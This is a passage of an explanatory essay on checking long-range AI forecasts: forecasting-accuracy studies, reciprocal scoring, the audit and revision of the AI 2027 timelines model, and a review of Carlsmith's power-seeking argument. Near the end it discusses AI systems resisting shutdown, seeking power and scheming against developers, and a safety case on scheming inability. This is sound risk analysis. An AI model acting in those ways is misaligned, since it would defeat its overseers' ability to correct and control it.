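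Grading the forecasts required a lot of judgement. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted telephones with screens for studying documents and photographs. He also predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have reached Mars, but that a manned expedition would be "in the works". Space agencies and companies did have plans by then, so whether he was right depends on how serious a plan has to be to count. Karnofsky thinks the results are mildly encouraging, and notes that recent forecasts of transformative AI draw on systematic surveys and other evidence that the writers lacked. But more careful forecasts aren't always more accurate, and three writers are a small sample. Their forecasts, like most old ones, also didn't include probabilities.

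The records of political forecasts are better, because Philip Tetlock asked forecasters precise questions and recorded their probabilities from the start. Some of his questions were about events 25 years ahead. When he published his main results in 2005, few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates. Muehlhauser reexamined the scores and found that accuracy had fallen less than he expected, though people often cite the results as evidence that experts do little better than chance beyond five years.

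*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) reports the accuracy of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not about which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster as the time horizon lengthened on topics where specialists had no advantage at short range.

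This is some of the best evidence that people can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but the researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Someone who expects national borders to stay nearly the same for 25 years will mostly be right. Long-range forecasts about AI are interesting largely because so many people expect rapid change.

### Short-range accuracy as a guide

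If good short-range forecasters were also good at long range, we could score people on questions that resolve next year and trust the best scorers' forecasts for 2100. This would be very useful for existential risk, where skilled people disagree widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

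The choice between the experts' forecasts and the superforecasters' can decide a policy. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether faster science is worth the danger from engineered viruses. He calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. With the experts' figures, one version of his model counts against speeding up science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of current welfare. With the superforecasters' figures, it does so only if the future is worth vastly more than that.

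When 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. On this evidence, we can't use the scores to decide whose risk estimates to believe.

It would be a mistake to conclude that forecasting skill has nothing to do with beliefs about risk. Even if all 169 participants are in the comparison, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Scores on 38 questions are also a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is:

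$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences in skill. If reliability is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.25 will appear as 0.125, which a study of this size would usually fail to detect. So the tournament gives reason to doubt a strong link, but could easily have missed a modest one.

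Another reason to expect a weak correlation is that the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar forecasts on 45 shorter-range indicators. If two people expect the same things over the next few years, we can't use their scores to judge which of them is right about the end of the century.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't be conclusive, because a habit that helps with short-range forecasts can hurt with long-range ones. If an event has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who ignores it will look sensible in about 98 years out of 100. But the chance that it happens at least once in 75 years is $1 - 0.98^{75} \approx 78\%$. A good record on one-year forecasts is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has allowed for this cumulative risk.

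More of the questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts' view by nine to one, but a "no", which both groups thought much more likely, would favour the superforecasters' view by only $0.99/0.91$, or about 1.09 to one.

### Reciprocal scoring

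*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward careful forecasts that nobody can check. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast and is paid more the closer she gets. If she expects the others to work hard and forecast well, her best way to predict their median is to work out the right answer herself.

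In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If they all say zero, none of them can gain by working harder alone, so the prize by itself doesn't guarantee careful work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

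This assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer. That may be roughly true for forecasts of next month's oil price, but it was not true for forecasts of extinction. Participants in the tournament typically spent dozens of hours on their forecasts and could win prizes for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

Karger and colleagues also give a more general model, in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. A forecaster's best answer is then

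$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha + \pi}$$

where $E[\theta]$ is her estimate of the truth, $E[\bar f]$ is what she expects the others to say on average, and $\alpha$ and $\pi$ measure how much she cares about the truth and the prize. She reports her honest belief if she expects the others to share it on average. If she believes 10%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about the prize, she should report 4%.

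Shared information can have the same effect even when nobody thinks the others are biased. Suppose all the forecasters have read a published estimate of 2% for some risk, and one forecaster's own research points to 10%. She weights the two equally and believes the risk is 6%. Her best guess is that the others' own research points to 6% on average. If they average that with the published 2%, they will say about 4%, so she will come closest to them by saying 4%.

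If the others adjust their answers in the same way, though, she should expect them to say 3%, then 2.5%, and so on towards 2%. When everyone cares only about the prize, they all end up repeating the published estimate, and their own research is wasted. If they care equally about the truth and the prize, she reports about 4.7%, which is closer to what she believes but still below it. The model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information, but forecasters of AI risk have usually read many of the same reports.

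The best test of the method used questions whose answers would soon be known. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked about 1,300 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes only by lottery.

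| Group | Median error, relative to the lottery group's average |
|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

The errors are in standard deviations, and lower is better. The lottery group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raised its average. People did about equally well whether they were trying to match the truth or the superforecasters, and both groups beat the group with no reason to be accurate. On a second measure, which covered full ranges as well as best guesses, those rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly but significantly worse than those rewarded for accuracy.

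So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring. But the experiment worked partly because the target forecasts, which came from superforecasters, were close to the truth. We don't know whether the target forecasts for extinction by 2100 are accurate.

Karger and colleagues also ran a trial on questions that nobody can fully resolve. In August 2020, two teams of 12 strong forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams didn't communicate, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. The researchers take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers, and later studies supported parts of the ranking. A three-week stay-at-home order ranked as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

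The teams also forecast total deaths, which we can check. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was almost 379,000. Their combined median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Both teams had access to the same epidemiological models and news, so they could agree with each other and still be badly wrong. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average.

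The tournament on existential risk used a version of the method. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who better predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. Among superforecasters, the fifth who were best at predicting others' views put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. This looks like a reason to believe the lower estimate.

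One objection is that the method rewards people for knowing the consensus. If most superforecasters think extinction is very unlikely, someone who agrees with them will find them easier to predict, whether or not that view is right. Someone with a good but unpopular argument for high risk can score well only by predicting that the others will reject it.

Part of the gap could come from how errors are measured. Suppose the group's median is 1%, and each person's guess of the median falls halfway between the true median and her own forecast. Someone who believes 0.4% guesses 0.7% and is off by 0.3 percentage points. Someone who believes 7% guesses 4% and is off by 3 points. If errors are measured in percentage points, the second person looks ten times worse at predicting others, even though both made the same kind of mistake.

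Karger and colleagues reply that the consensus is worth knowing if it comes from people with good track records. They also think large teams protect useful information that few people have. If each member of a 50-person team has an independent 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that the whole team misses it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who has found it can therefore assume that the other team knows it too.

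The first part of this reply relies on good short-range forecasters also being good at long range, and the tournament produced no evidence of that. If they are, predicting their forecasts well is some evidence of good judgement about 2100. Otherwise, the 0.4% mainly reflects what people who understand superforecasters tend to believe. The second part works better for facts than for judgements, because a team may find an argument for high risk and still reject it.

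Reciprocal scoring may be more useful for questions where skilled people's judgement is itself informative. In *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using it to assess how insightful an explanation is, or how much we would learn about a long-range question from the answer to a short-range one. Rewarding people for predicting such judgements should at least encourage them to think carefully about the answers.

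### Probabilities that contradict each other

As with conditional trees, we can catch a forecaster contradicting herself without waiting for any outcome. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that AI systems will do most AI research by 2040, and a 30% chance that, if they do, some government will take over an AI company by then. Call these events A and B. Then

$$P(B) \ge P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12$$

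If she says elsewhere that B has an 8% chance, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

The error could cost her money. By her own numbers, £12 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if both A and B happen, and £8 is a fair price for one that pays £100 if B happens. Someone could sell her the first ticket and buy the second from her, making £4. Whenever she collects £100 on the first ticket, she owes £100 on the second, so she can never win the £4 back.

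It will also cost her accuracy. If she changes both the 12% for "A and B" and the 8% for B to 10%, the sum of her squared errors on the two will be lower whatever happens:

| Outcome | With 12% and 8% | With 10% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both happen | 1.6208 | 1.6200 |
| B happens without A | 0.8608 | 0.8200 |
| B does not happen | 0.0208 | 0.0200 |

The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any contradictory set of probabilities, there is a consistent set with a better Brier score in every possible outcome.

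Such a check requires several related forecasts from the same person. The chance of AGI by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2035, and the chance of extinction from any cause can't be lower than the chance of extinction from AI. Simple slips are common enough to be worth looking for. In the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring, the researchers excluded 72 people for giving impossible ranges on at least two questions, for example by setting their 25th percentile above their median. Researchers now run similar checks on AI systems' forecasts.

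Consistency checks work best on individual forecasters, because a group's medians can contradict each other even when no member has made a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction from AI and zero from anything else. Another gives 1% for a pandemic and zero for anything else, and a third gives zero for everything. The median is zero for every cause, but 1% for extinction overall.

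Some inconsistencies in forecasts come from how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Both formats express the same probability, so the two sets of answers can't both be good estimates. A researcher at the institute expected the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter when people disagree about whether a risk is 1% or 6%.

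There is some evidence that people whose answers are consistent with each other forecast better. In 2013 Christopher Karvetski and colleagues gave more weight to people whose answers were more consistent and corrected the contradictions in each person's answers. This improved the accuracy of the group's forecasts by up to 30% over a simple average. People who avoid contradictions probably think more carefully. The study used questions with known answers, so we can't assume an improvement of that size for forecasts about 2060.

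However, a forecaster can pass every consistency check and still be completely wrong. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 90% can both be perfectly consistent, as long as each person's other forecasts fit their number. In the example, the 40% and the 30% are consistent with any probability for B from 12% to 72%, depending on how likely B is if A doesn't happen. And when a check does find a contradiction, it doesn't show which number to change. She could raise B to 12%, lower A to about 27%, or lower the chance of B given A to 20%. To choose between them, she needs evidence about AI research and governments.

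## Checking a quantitative forecasting model

A checker starts by rerunning the model's code and comparing it with the written description. Next she asks what justifies the shape of each curve, changes the inputs to see how much the result changes, and runs the model on past data. She also looks for inputs that don't affect the result, because readers may trust a forecast because of evidence that had no effect on it.

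### The AI 2027 timelines model

Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch built a model to accompany *AI 2027*. The model estimates when developers will have a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI system that can do the work of an AI company's programmers 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

The simpler of its two methods starts from METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that the next doubling would take four and a half months. Jurkovic expected a superhuman coder at a horizon of a month and a half of work, and Lifland expected one at ten years. The program calculates when the horizon will reach the chosen level and adds a few months for the system to become cheap and fast. It then moves the date earlier because AI systems should speed up AI research in the meantime. It repeats the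 calculation many times, drawing inputs at random from ranges the forecasters set, to produce a spread of dates.

The forecasters gave a roughly 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, and about the same probability to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique of the AI 2027 timelines model that was nearly as long as the model's documentation. The AI blogger thezvi went through the critique point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, accepting some objections and dismissing others as nitpicks.

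### Comparing the code with the description

The model's code was public and only about 300 lines long, so titotal could run it. It seemed to start each simulation on the day it was run. If so, the same file could give different results on different days, and a checker would have to use the same start date for every run before she could tell whether a change in the inputs had changed the result.

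The written description was misleading in places. The program also applied the speedup from AI-assisted research to the "exponential" runs, so their doublings got shorter too and their growth wasn't actually exponential. thezvi points out that the model therefore has two separate sources of acceleration. A reader who rejected the 10% rule might ignore the superexponential runs and think she had removed the acceleration, but every other run contained some too. Lifland agreed that the documentation should have explained this.

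The best-known graph of the forecast had bigger problems. In its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. One data point had a horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two earliest models in METR's data were missing. The authors had drawn the curve themselves, rather than generating it with the program, to give a rough sense of their forecast. Two of them later posted a comparison of new METR results with the curve as weak evidence for the forecast. When Lifland plotted real runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the published curve didn't represent them well.

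### A curve that reaches infinity

The most important objection concerns the 10% rule. If the first doubling takes time $T_0$ and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, then $n$ doublings take

$$T_0\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = T_0\,\frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9}$$

As $n$ grows, $0.9^n$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $10\,T_0$, so all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the start of 2029. The formula doesn't include the starting horizon, so changing the starting horizon doesn't change this date.

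Suppose the horizon had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. Reaching Jurkovic's threshold would take nearly 36 extra doublings, which would add more than 13 years if every doubling took the same time, but adds 15 months on the 10% curve. When a Reddit user made this change in the full model, the median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

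thezvi agrees that something was wrong, but replies that the faster growth is supposed to begin only when AI systems can do tasks of at least several minutes. The authors always started from 15 minutes, so the fault didn't affect their forecast. He also thinks it is acceptable for a model to give nonsense after a point where progress becomes explosive, and the program does stop using the curve once the horizon reaches the threshold. These replies deal with the absurd cases. But the test also shows that on this curve the date depends almost entirely on the 4.5 months and the 10%, so those two numbers need good support.

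The authors gave several reasons to expect faster-than-exponential growth. One was that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them. This turned out to be evidence against such growth, because shorter delays make progress look faster than it was on a graph based on release dates. If a company finishes one model seven months before release and the next only one month before, and releases them two years apart, it finished them 30 months apart. thezvi agreed with titotal on this, and the authors dropped the argument.

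Another reason was that longer tasks may need few new skills. Someone who can carry out a one-year project can probably manage a two-year project, whereas going from one day to two may require learning to plan. titotal doubted that this holds for AI systems, which learn from examples, because far more tutorials and worked solutions exist for short tasks than for long ones. thezvi found the original argument convincing once a system has mastered the basic steps. Nobody has measured the effect, and even if it is real, it doesn't imply that each doubling should be 10% quicker rather than 3%.

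The authors also pointed to METR's finding that the horizon had doubled every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019. That is evidence of a speedup, but over so short a period, a single change to a faster exponential would look the same as continuing acceleration. METR suggested that companies might have got a one-off gain when they started training models to act as agents.

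METR's data can't settle which curve to use. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points, and they matched the data about equally well. By 2030, one curve had reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Lifland conceded that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible than his own.

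### Changing the inputs

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs, one at a time or together, to see how much its output changes. The original model allowed no uncertainty in the 10% figure or in the starting horizon. The table shows how many months it takes to get from a 15-minute horizon to each threshold if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, before any speedup from AI-assisted research. The table counts a month of work as 167 hours.

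| Each doubling is shorter by | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

For Lifland's threshold, going from 0% to 10% halves the wait. The first doubling time also matters a lot, because every number in the table is proportional to it. The forecasters' 80% range for it was 2.5 to 9 months, and at 9 months every wait would be twice as long.

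The table also shows why changing one input at a time isn't enough. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. The higher threshold adds 28 months if the doubling time is constant but only eight months on the 10% curve, so a checker who tested it only on that curve would conclude that the threshold hardly mattered.

Removing a whole mechanism from a model can also be informative. When titotal removed the speedup from AI-assisted research from the second method, Lifland's median date moved four years later, but the most likely date stayed about the same.

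### Running the model backwards

A backtest runs a forecasting method on past data to see whether it would have predicted what happened. titotal did something similar by running the formula for AI-assisted research backwards from 2025, which implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate in the same documentation was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

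The mismatch came from a subtle mistake. The forecasters set the current speed of research at about 1.1, intending this to mean 10% faster than without AI. But the formula gave speeds well below 1 a few years earlier, and the calculation depends on how speeds at different dates compare, so the 1.1 didn't mean what they intended.

thezvi accepts the arithmetic and thinks this part needed reworking. He adds that AI tools could have helped little until 2025 and then helped a lot, once they could work without constant supervision, so a poor fit to the past doesn't rule out rapid acceleration later. That's fair, but a forecaster who makes this argument can't also claim past data as support for the acceleration. Lifland wrote that he would have liked more empirical checks on the model, but that they weren't feasible if it was to include every factor he thought important.

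### Inputs that make no difference

The second method, which the authors preferred, appeared to use more evidence. It fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, to predict when AI systems would match the best human score of about 1.5. It then estimated how long it would take to get from there to a superhuman coder.

titotal found that the program contained nothing that used the RE-Bench data. Each forecaster had simply entered a range of dates. The fitted curve gave an 80% range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Jurkovic entered August 2025 to November 2026 and Lifland September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the curve had informed their judgement and that the documentation should have made this clear. thezvi defends the practice, since forecasters often do a calculation and then adjust the answer. The adjustment is reasonable, but a reader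 who saw the curve would have thought that the forecast rested on benchmark data when it rested on two people's estimates.

The curve also needed a maximum possible score, which the authors set at 2.0. They reported that values from 1.75 to 2.25 gave similar results. But all of those values are above 1.5, the score AI systems had to reach. With a maximum of 1.4, the curve would never reach it. A sensitivity analysis can be falsely reassuring if it covers too narrow a range.

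When titotal estimated the curve's maximum from the data, the curve levelled off almost at once, at about 0.5. The authors called that fit meaningless because METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. AI systems reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, so the authors were right to reject that maximum. titotal hadn't believed the fit either, and had used it to show that nobody can find the maximum of such a curve from its early part.

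Inputs can also contradict each other. The authors assumed that the horizon would be doubling every three months at one of the later steps. But the second method already used a three-month doubling time at a much earlier stage, and eight more doublings under the 10% rule would have cut it to little more than a month.

### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to correct the graph and the unclear passages. They also accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. By then Lifland had revised the model, adding uncertainty to the 10% figure, and the medians from the two methods had moved to 2029 and 2030. The revised version still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Lifland first wrote that the critique was unlikely to change his overall forecast significantly, but later edited this to say it plausibly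 would.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as evidence that work on AI risk needs formal peer review. thezvi replied, "This is the peer! This is the review!" One of his readers objected that journals review work before they publish it, whereas most people who will ever read *AI 2027* had read it before titotal's corrections. The public review found real errors within about two months, faster than many journals do, but it would have done more good before nearly a million people had visited the website.

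### Whether a flawed model can still inform decisions

titotal concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on models like this one and should look for plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland defended it as the "least bad" model available, and noted that publishing it was what allowed others to find its faults. thezvi argues that people have to make their decisions anyway, and that without a model they will rely on guesses that nobody can inspect. Someone who ignores the forecast and carries on as before is also betting on a view of the future.

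These arguments are good reasons to use some estimate, but how much weight this one deserves depends on the decision. Lifland calculated that even without the superexponential curve, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be above 10% if the rest of the model was right. A government deciding whether to have an emergency plan might make the same choice whether the chance was 10% or 40%. A student deciding whether to leave university to work on AI safety might choose differently, so the faults in the model matter a lot for her decision.

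The source of a model's inputs also matters. If forecasters choose the inputs by judgement, partly because the resulting dates seem sensible, the output is mostly their judgement in a more organised form. It can still be useful if they have forecast well before, but it isn't additional evidence for their opinion.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues replaced the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the automation of coding, then of the judgement needed to choose good experiments, and finally the growth of AI systems' abilities after people have left the process. With median inputs, the old model's superexponential version had put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one puts it in December 2031. The authors break down the five years roughly as follows:

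| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI systems speed up research less before they become superhuman coders | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | 1 year |

The largest change concerned the part of the model that had looked wrong when titotal ran it backwards. Some of the change came from fixing a bug in how the program filled in the speedups between the present and the superhuman coder, and some from correcting an assumption the authors hadn't realised they were making. In the old model, if AI systems permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Nobody could have found this assumption by looking for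 bugs, because the code did what the authors had designed it to do.

The AI Futures Project reports that these improvements to the model changed its members' views more than the new evidence about AI did. News reports misdescribed the change, so the project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland also adds time to his forecast for mistakes that nobody has found yet. With his inputs, the new model forecasts that all coding at an AI company, a somewhat easier milestone, will be automated in late 2030. His own median is mid-2032, partly because of this adjustment. He made a similar adjustment to the old model and was glad he did.

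The authors kept the superexponential curve. They argue that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. They admit that this depends on how one interprets the horizon. METR measures whether a system succeeds at a task, not whether it does better than a person, so a system that beats everyone but still fails more often on longer tasks would have a finite horizon. Readers can now switch to an exponential curve on the project's website. When Kokotajlo did this and kept his other inputs, the projected date for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the projected date was 2030 even on an exponential curve.

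An outside check by Thomas Kwa found the same weak point. He reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the input controlling how much easier each doubling gets could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. He thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to determine this input, and would rather measure how much AI tools speed up research. Kokotajlo also says he would prefer to extrapolate such data if enough existed. So the revised model met many of titotal's objections, but its dates still depended heavily on the assumption titotal had criticised most.

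### A simpler model as a check

Kwa then tested the AI Futures Model by building a smaller one, with 8 inputs in place of 33. It doesn't use time horizons and leaves out superexponential growth. Instead, the share of AI research that AI systems can do, $f$, rises along an S-shaped curve as computing power and software improve. People do the rest, and because they are the slow part, research speeds up by a factor of

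$$\frac{1}{1-f}$$

Research goes twice as fast if AI systems can do half the tasks and 100 times as fast if they can do 99%. The model's median date for reaching 99% is 2032.

In his sensitivity analysis, Kwa found that the two most important inputs are how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much better AI systems must become to automate more of the work. His range for the second implies that going from 50% to 73% automation could take between a 4.5-fold and a 67-fold gain in effective computing power, which combines hardware with software efficiency. Pushing the date past 2036 generally requires pessimistic values for both inputs, so varying them one at a time would make late dates look less likely than they are.

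The two models differ greatly in complexity but give similar dates, which is mildly reassuring. It suggests that the larger model's extra detail isn't what produces a date in the early 2030s. But the agreement isn't independent confirmation, because Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses, taken partly from other timeline models. He spent about 15 hours on the work and doesn't put much weight on the exact dates. The model mainly describes AI systems automating research, and they automated very little of it before 2025, so a backtest probably isn't feasible.

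### Biological anchors

Critics of Cotra's biological anchors report mostly attacked its inputs and structure, not its code. The report's date for AGI depends on how much computation is needed to train something like a human brain and on how fast developers' computing power and software efficiency will grow.

Jennifer Lin's 2022 review focused on the model's inputs. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, Lin argues that nobody knows how much of the brain's activity matters for general intelligence, and that this uncertainty may outweigh all the others. A reader with a different view of the brain may therefore see no reason to accept the model's date.

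An error in the brain estimate matters less when effective computing power grows faster. Suppose the estimate is 1,000 times too high. If effective computing power grows tenfold every three years, the forecast will be nine years too late. Kwa assumes that computing power currently grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, or 13-fold combined. At that rate, the same error makes the forecast less than three years too late.

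Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected to the model's structure in 2021. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. If he is right, better inputs can't fix a model built this way. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers with brains in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Moravec later changed the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts of this kind have a surprisingly good record, and cites Moravec along with Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who both predicted AGI for the late 2020s. But Moravec's first date passed without human-level AI, and the other dates haven't arrived, so the record isn't yet enough to refute Yudkowsky's objection.

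In 2022 Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. New inputs alone can move a forecast by years, as a related model by Tom Davidson shows. He used Cotra's method to estimate the computation that AGI needs, and added the effect of AI systems automating research. With his original inputs, the model gave 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, computing power and software have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and the newer figures move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Rerunning an old model with inputs measured since then is a partial backtest, and it can be done before the final forecast can be checked. It can show that the modeller was wrong about computing trends, but not whether brain-sized computation is enough for AGI.

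### Who does the checking

Few models get this much attention. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic outside checks of the influential ones, and note that single teams or individuals built most of them. The biological anchors model received thoughtful critiques, but few people built rival versions. In weather and economic forecasting, competing groups routinely check each other's models this way.

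titotal's audit and Kwa's simpler model are exceptions, and neither came from a standing programme of checks. titotal worked in spare time, and had meant to ignore *AI 2027* until a video about it drew millions of views. If outsiders choose what to check by its fame, they will probably miss similar mistakes in models that only a few officials or investors use.

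## Reviewing a conceptual argument

A reviewer can check a philosophical argument about AI methodically, even though it has no code to rerun and often no data to compare it with. She writes down exactly what the author wants to prove and lists the premises, including any the author left unstated. She asks whether the conclusion follows, which premise it depends on most, and whether any word changes meaning partway through. When she finds an objection, she works out what it would refute if correct.

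### The conclusion and the premises

The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) suits this kind of review well, because Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, numbered its premises and gave each a probability. The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some powerful kind of work, such as science or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they would gain from having power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

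The conclusion is that such systems will seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The conclusion doesn't cover people misusing AI, so showing that misuse is unlikely doesn't refute it.

Authors often support a weaker claim than the one they end with, so it helps to state the conclusion exactly. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the argument that AI systems will resist being turned off because resisting helps with most goals. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that they will resist in ways that cause an existential catastrophe, which would itself get in the way of many goals. The paper concludes that the argument needs stronger premises than its defenders have supported.

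Carlsmith gives six premises. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people will be able to build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
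| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Numbered premises also let other people collect evidence for each one separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches each of Carlsmith's premises to a similar claim of its own, but notes that the claims and premises aren't identical. One of its claims is that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Carlsmith's corresponding premise also requires a trillion dollars of damage, so evidence for the claim may give his premise much less support.

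### Whether the conclusion follows

Because each probability is conditional on the earlier premises, Carlsmith can multiply them:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051$$

Carlsmith's 5% is the probability that all six premises are true, in which case the conclusion is true too. But the conclusion could still be true if one premise is false. For example, someone might release a dangerous system by accident, even though nobody found it attractive to deploy. Carlsmith therefore treats 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Refuting one premise rules out this route to catastrophe but may leave others open.

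Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) to show that a model was unable to scheme, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims against its developers' wishes. It argued that the model could not scheme if it lacked either stealth or awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that this doesn't follow, because a model with stealth alone could still do severe harm if someone supplied the relevant information in its prompt. To fix the argument, the developers would have to show that the model lacks both abilities. The reviewers labelled each objection with the claim it challenged. Two of them worked separately on different branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work, a practice that is easy to copy.

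Carlsmith also gives a shorter version of his argument, with three premises to which he assigns probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. This version drops the requirement of strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer version and some others. Its probability should therefore be at least as high, but it comes to 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the longer version. Carlsmith rounds both to 5%, and the inconsistency is far too small to matter.

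### The premises that matter most

Raising each of the first five probabilities by ten percentage points increases the overall probability from 5.1% to 12.0%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. So two people who each stay within ten points of Carlsmith on every premise can differ nearly sevenfold on the conclusion. When Carlsmith tried low and high values that he found defensible, his results ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

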